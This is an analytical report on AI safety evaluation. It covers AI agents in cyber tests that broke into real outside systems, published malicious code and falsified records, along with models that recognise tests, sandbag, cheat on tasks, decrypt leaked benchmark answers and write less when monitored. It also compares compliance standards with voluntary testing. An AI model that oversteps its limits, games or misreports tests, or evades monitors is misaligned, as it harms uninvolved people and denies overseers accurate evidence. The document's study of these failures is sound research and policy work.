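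A review of old records can find behaviour that nobody thought to test for, if it covers enough of them. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but otherwise generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search involved a break-in. A random 1% sample of those runs would have about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have only a 47% chance.

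Reviewing all the records requires AI models, which also make mistakes. The search that missed the January incident relied on an AI agent. Anthropic later ran new monitors over the records of its three main incidents. Monitors that can block a model's actions as it works caught the incidents reliably, but one that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The records can also be false. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated.

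Once a review has found a failure, researchers can build a test to measure it. Anthropic recreated, without a real internet connection, the situation in which Mythos 5 had published its malicious package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The drop suggests that newer models are less prone to this failure, but Anthropic is cautious because the models said they thought, correctly this time, that the exercise was a simulation.

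AISI ran similar experiments, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor excuse for what it does there, and the researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

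### Failures before release

A check at release would have come too late for most of these incidents. The research models at OpenAI and Anthropic had no release date, so a rule tied to release would never have applied to them. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems while Anthropic was still developing the model. OpenAI's first warnings came during training, in May, two months before the break-in.

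The law is weakest at this stage. Even where the EU Code and California's SB 53 cover it, neither requires a company to check that a test environment is sealed before running an agent in it.

Anthropic's own security work had the same gap. In April, the company began a large effort to protect its systems from attackers and from its own agents, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run in outside companies' environments. One possible reason is that a test range of fictional companies looks harmless because it contains nothing worth stealing, although the danger came from the agent and its open connection.

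Both companies point out that their products have safeguards that were switched off for the tests. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. This is good evidence that an ordinary customer is unlikely to set off the same events. But Anthropic lets some partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, for purposes that include defensive work. A filter for hacking would also probably have let the false police tip through, because filling in a form is normal for an agent.

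### Harm from the tests themselves

None of the affected people and companies had agreed to take part. Hugging Face had to investigate a break-in and replace its login credentials. Fifteen systems ran malicious code, another company lost records, and several public agencies had to work out what a model had done on their websites. Developers run cyber tests to protect the public from a model's abilities, but in these cases the tests harmed some members of the public.

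Longer and more frequent testing increases this risk. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and at that rate ten million runs would include about 425 attacks on real systems. Cyber tests also reward persistence, and developers run them many thousands of times. A larger budget gives an agent more time to do damage. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

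The average rate hides large differences between tests. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from a single scenario, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real one. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of runs, so ten trial runs would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one such case. Closely watching a few runs before each large batch could therefore reveal the most dangerous set-ups with little effort, although it would miss rarer problems.

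Anthropic paused cyber tests in July and has since resumed them under new rules. It asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices, and says it follows them internally:

- run cyber tests in an isolated environment, by default without internet access, and verify the isolation before every test;
- have the model look for ways out first, under close human supervision and with no internet connection;
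- confirm that every task has a solution;
- state which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions ("do not access the internet") and not as descriptions ("you have no internet access");
- monitor each run live, and end it and alert a person if the model goes out of bounds.

The third rule addresses flawed tasks, a cause that several incidents share. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks, and so did the agents that first broke OpenAI's rules in May. Anthropic has some experimental evidence that flawed tasks also matter in training. It deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that could be passed by cheating. In simulations, this model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems to complete a task. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same simulations. Checking that tasks work is tedious but fairly inexpensive,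 and it also makes test scores more accurate.

Clearer instructions would probably help with some models more than others. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when they gave it better evidence that the internet was real. Because the interventions differed, these results don't prove that Mythos 5 would ignore an explicit ban, but a developer would be unwise to rely on wording alone.

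After the October cases, Anthropic went further and cut live web access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, because most agents have internet access in real use. A developer can build copies of websites or have another model imitate them, as OpenAI does when it replays old sessions. But a copy contains only what its designers thought to include, so it might lack something like a murder tip line.

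In SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, Klingebiel, an outside critic, argues that OpenAI first portrayed the model as having gone rogue instead of admitting that the company had messed up its experiment. The criticism fits the early announcement better than the later technical account, which describes the missed warnings in some detail. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, first blaming the set-up and later blaming the model as well. In both companies' incidents, either a sealed environment or a better-behaved model would have spared the victims. A developer can verify that the environment is sealed before a test starts, but it runs the test partly because it doesn't yet know how the model will behave.

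### Companies that look and companies that don't

OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest public lists of incidents, but this is weak evidence that their models are the worst. A company that has five serious incidents in a year, reads all its records and publishes everything it finds will report five. A company that has 50 and also publishes everything it finds, but reads only 2% of its records, will report one on average. If it kept its findings private, it would appear to have had none.

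The 2026 cases suggest that incidents can go unnoticed unless developers search for them. Anthropic started its search only because OpenAI had gone public, and the first two victims it reached had noticed nothing. Without that search, the incidents might never have been discovered. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other providers, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. A developer that runs comparable tests and has reported no incidents may have tighter controls or may not have searched for incidents.

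Companies that disclose failures also face a backlash they would avoid by staying silent. Anthropic's reports led to headlines about a false murder tip, and OpenAI's led to talk of a crackdown in Australia. If politicians and customers punish every admission equally, they give companies a reason to look less hard for failures.

Companies that publish their failures still choose which ones to publish and when, and publishing a case does not excuse a delay in telling the people it affected. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI did, and OpenAI probably could not have kept its part secret for long once the two companies had shared what they knew. Anthropic notified Philadelphia's police two days before it published its report. The Australian government did not hear about the Medicare breach for about three months.

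Readers also can't compare the totals directly. OpenAI's 19 cases aren't equivalent to AISI's 19 out-of-scope actions, because an AISI action is a single step by one model, while an OpenAI case can involve many agents. Anthropic counted four runs against the same company as one incident. The totals would be more useful if each company said how many records it searched, how it searched them and what it counted as an incident. Anthropic gave the size of both its searches and has promised clear criteria for what it will report and when.

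## Do tests lose value when models recognise them or developers reuse them?

Developers test a model to predict how it will behave in real use. The prediction can be wrong if the model recognises the test and acts differently because of it. Researchers call a model's belief that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", whether or not the belief is correct or changes the model's behaviour. The prediction can also be wrong if the developer has used the same questions to choose among many versions of the model, or if the answers have leaked.

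### How testers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to detect test awareness is to read the reasoning that most advanced models write out before they act, and count how often it mentions a test. Hobbhahn (2025) recalls in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Apollo Research first saw a model mention a test unprompted with Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. A model's actions can also reveal awareness. For example, some models search their test environment for files with names like "grader.py".

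Testers can also ask the model directly whether it is in a test. Asking measures how well the model can tell, while counting its remarks measures how often the subject comes up unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both in four models that played research assistants at an AI company. Testers who ask also need to include real conversations, because a model that always answers "test" would identify every test correctly. Suppose a model answers "test" in 90% of tests and 30% of real conversations. If it behaved well only when it suspected a test, it would behave well in 90% of tests but only 30% of real conversations.

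A third method uses a probe, a small program that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in a model's internal activity. A probe can detect awareness of being tested that the model never writes down, but it may instead be detecting something that tends to occur in tests, such as implausible company names. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appears to distinguish most tests from real use.

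### How often models recognise tests

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied scheming in OpenAI's o3 model. The model occasionally wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI later traced the origin of these remarks in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). During a stage of training that rewarded only ability, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model made such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability, so the model had not begun to call every task a test.

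The researchers also counted a broader habit they call metagaming, in which the model reasons about how someone might grade or watch it, whatever the task itself says. They had to read many records by hand to find it, because the model used unexpected words and a search for "test" would have missed much of it. The model wrote about "watchers" and a "scoreboard", and used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, for almost anything related to AI safety.

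Anthropic's figures come mostly from its automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 13% of the transcripts, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions*. The rate in Sonnet 5 was significantly higher than in earlier models. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure, in which an investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested seems to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

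UK AISI reported the highest figure. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 43%, because a model can consider that possibility without believing it, let alone acting on it.

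The trend extends beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of voiced awareness Apollo had seen up to then. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning situations that tempt a model to misbehave. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

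A change in how often models mention being tested may not reflect a change in how often they recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6, but that Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them. Forkast reports that Apollo found voiced awareness of testing in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may write about them less.

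The second explanation has become more plausible. UK AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, and OpenAI's agents write noticeably less when they know a monitor is reading. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. In its August risk report, Anthropic says one limit of its assessment is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

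### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model that recognises a test may behave better because of it, or it might have behaved just as well without recognising it. To find out which, researchers have to change the model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes too.

In the 2025 work on o3, covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers reduced the model's awareness of the test and less common when they increased it. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and became active when the model read emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed these representations, the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.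 Apollo, which also tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic has seen only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour from recognising tests, although this model mentions tests more than its predecessors did.

An informal experiment suggests a bigger effect in one of the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot task with a forbidden shortcut and added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a fivefold drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Fable 5.2 also cheated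 on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws, so its good results on the author's other honeypots may be a poor guide to its behaviour in routine work.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models studied doing worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how the models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the two settings. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was for. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong one made them substantially worse.

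These findings may be compatible with the Fable 5.2 result. The added line identified the task as a test and also specified that it measured behaviour, which is close to stating the objective. A model that thinks a task measures hacking skill may ignore a warning that it would obey if it thought the task measured obedience.

Mythos 5 attacked real people during UK AISI's cyber test, which shows how a model's wrong belief about a test can do harm. In replications, Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Awareness of being tested therefore doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. For the same reason, cheema objects that Anthropic's 43% figure doesn't show how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

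A model that recognises a test can also hide its ability by deliberately doing badly, which testers call sandbagging. In one scenario, OpenAI told o3 that a score above a certain level would block its release. Awareness of the test rose during training in this version of the scenario but not in one where a low score would block release. The share of runs with misbehaviour rose from 1.7% at the end of that training stage to 10.8% in the finished model. If a model sandbagged a test of dangerous abilities, a developer whose safety framework sets a limit on those abilities would get a falsely low reading.

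A simple calculation shows how much awareness could matter in the worst case. Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of its tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in a fraction r of all test runs, its rate in the runs it doesn't recognise is

r / (1 − a)

If r is 2% and a is 80%, the result is 10%, five times the measured rate. If a tester sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs but the model recognised 96% of them as tests, only 40 runs are informative. Those 40 can rule out a failure rate above about 7%, whereas 1,000 informative runs would rule out a rate above 0.3%. The effect in real models is probably much smaller than in this worst case, since Mythos 5 misbehaved even when it thought it was in a simulation.

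### Why reusing a test inflates scores

Reusing a test can also make scores less reliable, even if the model doesn't recognise it. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model that would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. It tests them on the same 400 questions and releases the version with the highest score. By luck alone, a version's score typically differs from 70% by about 2.3 points. The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 times that far above 70%, at almost 76%. On 400 new questions, the released version would score about 70%.

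| Versions compared | Average inflation on 400 questions | Average inflation on 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 7.4 points | 2.3 points |

The table assumes that each version's luck is independent. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the inflation. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, picking the best of 100 versions on a 400-question test adds about four points instead of almost six.

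The developer in this example only used the score to make a choice, without cheating or training on the questions. Yet each such choice carries a little information about the test into the model, and real developers make many of them when they select training data, instructions and safeguards.

The effect on safety tests can be worse, because developers often look for a result with no failures at all. If 100 versions each fail on 1% of prompts, any one of them has a 1.8% chance of passing all 400 prompts in a test, but there is an 84% chance that at least one of the 100 will. A developer that releases that version and applies the rule of three would announce a failure rate below 0.75%, when the true rate is 1%. The rule works only if the developer did not use the same prompts to choose the version.

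Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a partial solution in *The reusable holdout*. They showed the problem with data in which the labels were random, so no program could beat 50% accuracy on new examples. An analyst who kept consulting the same held-back data to choose variables ended up with an apparent accuracy above 60%. Their method puts a program between the analyst and the held-back data:

1. The analyst develops a model on one set of data, while the program keeps another set hidden.
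2. For each question the analyst asks, the program compares the answers from the two sets.
3. If they are close, it returns only the answer from the visible set, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the hidden one.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden answer with some random noise added, and deducts this from a fixed budget.

The hidden set stays useful much longer this way because it reveals information only when the analyst has begun to overfit. An AI developer could do the same by having a separate team or an outside evaluator hold the hidden questions. But the method works best with large test sets, since the noise would hide small differences on a test of a few hundred questions.

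### Leaked questions and the end of a yardstick

A model can also learn test answers directly from its training data, which researchers call contamination. If a model can solve 60% of questions it hasn't seen and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test, it will score about 64%. The developer may not know this has happened, because training data includes much of the public web, where people post test questions in papers, blogs and code repositories.

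SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for a long time the most quoted measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI declared that it had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first flaw raises scores, while the second lowers them. If the tests for a tenth of the problems reject every correct solution except the original one, a model that has never seen those problems should score at most about 90%, so a higher score would suggest memorisation.

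An agent with web access can find leaked answers during the test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information online, and its answers have leaked onto the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers. In these cases, contamination depended on evaluation awareness, because the model could look for the answers only after it had worked out which test it was taking. Encryption keeps answers out of ordinary search results and training data, but it gives little protection against an agent that can find the file and write code to decrypt it.

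### Fresh questions, realistic settings and other remedies

New questions are the most direct remedy for leaks and overfitting. A test written last week can't be in the training data of a model that finished training last month. The test loses this advantage once its questions are public or the developer starts choosing model versions by their scores on it. Held-back questions last longer, but each result the developer sees reveals a little about them, so an evaluator can keep them useful for longer by reporting results less often. Neither remedy helps much with evaluation awareness, because a new honeypot can look as artificial as an old one.

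More realistic settings address awareness more directly. Williams and colleagues designed OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations partly for this purpose. OpenAI also reports that reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and in about 0.01% of conversations with its own coding agents. It reports a rate of 58.3% for the finished o3 in one alignment test, which asks for an impossible piece of code. These figures come from different models and count different units, but the gap is so large that the test settings probably explain part of it. Realism is harder to achieve for agents, which also need convincing tools and websites.

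Testers can also compare a model's behaviour with and without cues that it is in a test, as in the Fable 5.2 experiment. This measures how the cues affect behaviour, which counting the model's remarks about being tested cannot do. It needs no access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can do it cheaply. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* used this method on 32,000 runs of six models and found that cues in the prompt predicted changes in refusals better than the models' written remarks about tests did. No single added cue had a clear effect after correction for the number of cues tried. A model may also recognise a scenario as a test after testers have removed every cue they can think of, so finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding a large one.

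By reading and altering a model's internal activity, testers can detect and suppress awareness of being tested that the model doesn't write down, without having to guess which cue gave the test away. This requires white-box access, and it is hard to suppress one concept without side effects. For example, a representation of "fake or suspicious content" might also help a model notice a scam, so a model without it could misbehave because it missed the scam rather than because it was unaware of the test. Testers can partly check for this by suppressing unrelated concepts to the same degree and seeing whether behaviour changes as much.

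Training a model not to think about tests is a riskier remedy. OpenAI warns that training a model against its written reasoning, or against probes, may just make it better at avoiding detection. In one scenario about falsified records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the ability stage and the finished o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped writing down its real reasons. METR (2026) was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, and says it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour.

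Developers can instead try to make test awareness harmless. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and allows it to say that it suspects a test. Testers would no longer need to fool a model that behaved this consistently, but they can confirm that it does only by using the methods above. Fable 5.2's change from 34% to 7% suggests that Anthropic's models do not yet behave the same way in both cases.

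### Comparing versions when tests wear out

Repeating a test makes results comparable but can also make the test less useful. Before Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic had reported results from a set of extreme scenarios in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Haiku 4.5 often said that it recognised a scenario, and because the set consisted of many variants of three stories, Anthropic assumed that the model recognised the rest without saying so. Anthropic decided not to publish full results, so readers could not compare Haiku 4.5 with earlier models on that test.

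Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same questions, because neither can get an easier set by luck. Suppose both would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. The difference between their overall scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points if each answers a different set of 400 questions, and about 2.3 points if both answer the same 400. A developer that used different questions for each model would need 800 per model to get the same precision.

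A developer can compare a new model with its predecessor without reusing old questions, by writing a new test and running both models on it. Suppose the predecessor scored 80% on the old test and the new model scores 88%, but on new questions of the same kind they score 74% and 76%. Most of the 8-point gain is then probably specific to the old test. The old test can often still detect a sudden drop in performance, so the developer can keep running it for that purpose and use the new one to decide whether the model has improved.

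Running the new tests on both a model and its predecessor requires continued access to the older model. Developers can keep a copy of everything they release, but outside evaluators often lose access when a company retires a model. Testing both models also doubles the computing required, which matters little for a list of questions but a lot for tests in which an agent works for days. The older model may also recognise fewer of the new scenarios as tests than its successor does, so a fair comparison of their behaviour requires measuring how often each model recognises that it is being tested.

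## How do voluntary programmes compare with compliance standards?

A compliance standard sets requirements in advance, and an assessor checks whether a product or company meets them. The result is a pass or fail, sometimes with a list of things to fix. Voluntary programmes such as long red-teaming exercises and embedded assessments are more open-ended. Testers start with a question about a model and follow up on what they find until they have an answer or run out of time.

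### What a compliance standard checks

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which include AI products for sensitive purposes such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to:

1. manage the product's risks, check the quality of its data, and test it against measures and thresholds set in advance;
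2. write technical documentation and set up a quality management system;
3. assess whether the product meets the Act's requirements;
4. sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and register the product in an EU database;
5. repeat the assessment after any substantial modification.

For most purposes on the Act's list, the company does all of this itself. Outside assessors take part mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

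The duties for sensitive purposes were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the proposed delay depended on whether technical standards and assessment bodies were ready. It did not affect general-purpose models, which have their own rules in the Act, including Article 55 for the most advanced ones. A conformity assessment examines whether a product suits its stated purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against.

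ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers a company's procedures for managing AI. To certify a company, an auditor reads its policies, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company follows them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The standard sets no limit on failure rates and no minimum time that a jailbreak should take to find, so a company whose procedures call for a weak test can pass if it runs that test every time. Certification is voluntary unless a customer requires it, so a compliance standard need not be a law.

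Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly audits of whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Trade groups including NetChoice called this premature because certified auditors, audit methods and settled safety standards did not yet exist. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the audits don't begin until 2028, and that an auditor can compare a company's conduct with its promises before experts agree on how to measure safety. But the promises have to be specific, because an auditor can check very little against a company's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input".

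### Where the two approaches differ

| | Compliance standards | Voluntary programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of weaker developers | Every company within the rule's scope | Mostly companies that already test a lot |
| Depth | Often limited to documents and procedures | Anything from nothing to months of work inside a company |
| Speed of adaptation | Years, if the rule prescribes methods | Days or weeks, if the company wants to change |
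| Comparability | High when everyone takes the same test; low when each company follows its own framework | Low, because companies choose their tests and settings |
| Publicity | A certificate or declaration, usually with few details | Anything from a long system card to a secret review |
| Consequence of failing | A fine, a lost certificate or a ban on sales | Mostly the company's own decision, plus bad press and lawsuits |

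Coverage matters because the least careful developers can account for most of the risk. Suppose that eight careful companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, and two careless ones each have a 20% chance. The chance of at least one failure is 41%. Halving the risk at each careful company lowers this to 39%, while a binding minimum that brings each careless company down to 5% lowers it to 17%. Deeper testing at the leading companies would do more good if only the most advanced models could cause the harm.

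Published ratings suggest that developers' safety practices differ widely. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts graded the safety practices of nine companies. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The grades apply to companies and don't certify any model. They also don't match participation in the EU Code very well. Mistral signed the Code but received an F, while Meta came fourth and was the most prominent developer that had not signed as of May. The index came out a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so later editions will be a better test of whether the Code raises standards.

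Comparing models is hard when each developer reports its own results and can change them. In September 2026, OpenAI edited several scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after publishing it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, went from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher figure came from a reasoning level customers can't buy, and that it was looking into restoring the lower one. Both figures may be accurate, but a reader needs to know which setting produced each. A standard that fixed the setting would solve this problem, while auditing each company against its own framework would not.

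When a voluntary test goes badly, the company largely decides what happens next. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, safety experts argued that the models might have entered a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause in development (Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026)). OpenAI stopped work with the research model, but it interpreted the policy itself. Courts may penalise the company later. OpenAI faces a class action over the attack, and California's attorney general can act against a large developer that breaks its published framework.

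EU fines could be much larger, though they may take years to impose. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### The case for voluntary depth

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that methods change faster than rules, which is true of detailed rules. The AI Act became law in August 2024, and the first companies with high-risk products will have to complete a conformity assessment 40 months later. If the time horizons of AI agents keep doubling every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, they will grow about fiftyfold in that time. A developer can react much faster, as Anthropic did when it paused its cyber tests in the same month that it found its first incidents. But Article 55, which leaves the choice of methods open, took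 effect on time. The argument is much stronger against a rule that prescribes particular tests than against a binding duty to test well.

Another argument is that most of the people who know how to test these models work for the companies that build them. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for advanced models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

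Expertise inside a company helps only if its leaders listen. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had called for faster model testing. Outsiders can also notice what insiders have missed, as METR did during its three weeks at Anthropic.

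Fixed requirements may also encourage companies to do no more than they must. If a code suggests 20 business days of testing, a manager can easily argue against testing for longer. Brundage and colleagues, who support independent audits, worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They want each audit to state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and the conclusions to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. For example, a company that added a powerful new tool the week after an audit could no longer cite the result.

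Ratings of safety frameworks give some idea of what companies do when nobody sets a minimum. Stelling and colleagues rated 12 companies and found that a company adopting the best-scoring practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Some companies had developed good practices voluntarily, but most others had not copied them.

The gap was largest in governance, which covers questions such as who can stop a release. The combined best practices would score 75% there, compared with a median of 20%. They would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. A law requiring every company to match the best existing commitments would therefore greatly improve governance but leave testing rather weak. Better tests require research that no company has yet turned into a commitment.

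### The case for binding minimums

The main argument for a binding minimum is that competition shortens testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)). GPT-4 was tested for six months, but some testers had only days to test o3. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, these testers described the work as less thorough, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

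OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Critics had also complained that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of its models, and the company answered that these were nearly identical to the final ones.

The reply about automation is partly convincing. A program can try thousands of jailbreaks overnight, so the number of days is a poor measure of effort. But some of the work still needs people, which is why a full METR evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. METR also said that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that it expected more elicitation to produce higher scores (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*).

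Testing time has not simply kept shrinking since then. OpenAI's private red-teamers had five weeks with GPT-5.6 in 2026. They did a different job from the people in the Financial Times report, so the figures don't show that OpenAI reversed course. But they do show that a company under heavy competition can still give testers several weeks.

Competition might shorten testing even when every company would prefer to test for longer. For example, suppose two rivals can each test for one week or five. The four extra weeks save a company an average of $50 million in damage to its own business. If only one company tests for five weeks, it loses $80 million in sales to the other. The table shows the first company's gain compared with what it would get if both tested for one week.

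| | Rival tests for one week | Rival tests for five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests for one week | 0 | +$80 million |
| Company tests for five weeks | −$30 million | +$50 million |

The company earns more by testing for one week, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both test for one week and gain nothing, although each would have earned $50 million if both had tested for five. A law requiring five weeks of testing would make both better off. NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* reports that the computer scientist Justin Cappos raises this problem when he argues that competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls on their own.

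The result depends on how much of the harm the company pays for. If the extra weeks saved it $100 million instead of $50 million, it would choose five weeks whatever its rival did, and the law would be unnecessary. Lawsuits, insurance and reputation all increase the share of the harm that the company pays for. They work least well for the worst disasters, since a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

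Companies can also withdraw a voluntary commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Some of these changes may have been sensible, because early pledges relied on thresholds that proved hard to measure. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes what it changed and why.

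Governments also weaken or delay their requirements. New York removed an audit requirement from its RAISE Act after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules before most of them took effect. But a company can revise its policy overnight, without the public debate that a legislature usually has to hold.

Companies can easily leave the newest voluntary agreement. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment to independent audits, stronger internal controls and a board-level committee to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomes the approach, though its full title mentions remaining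 questions. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the agreement a start.

### A review that nobody outside can check

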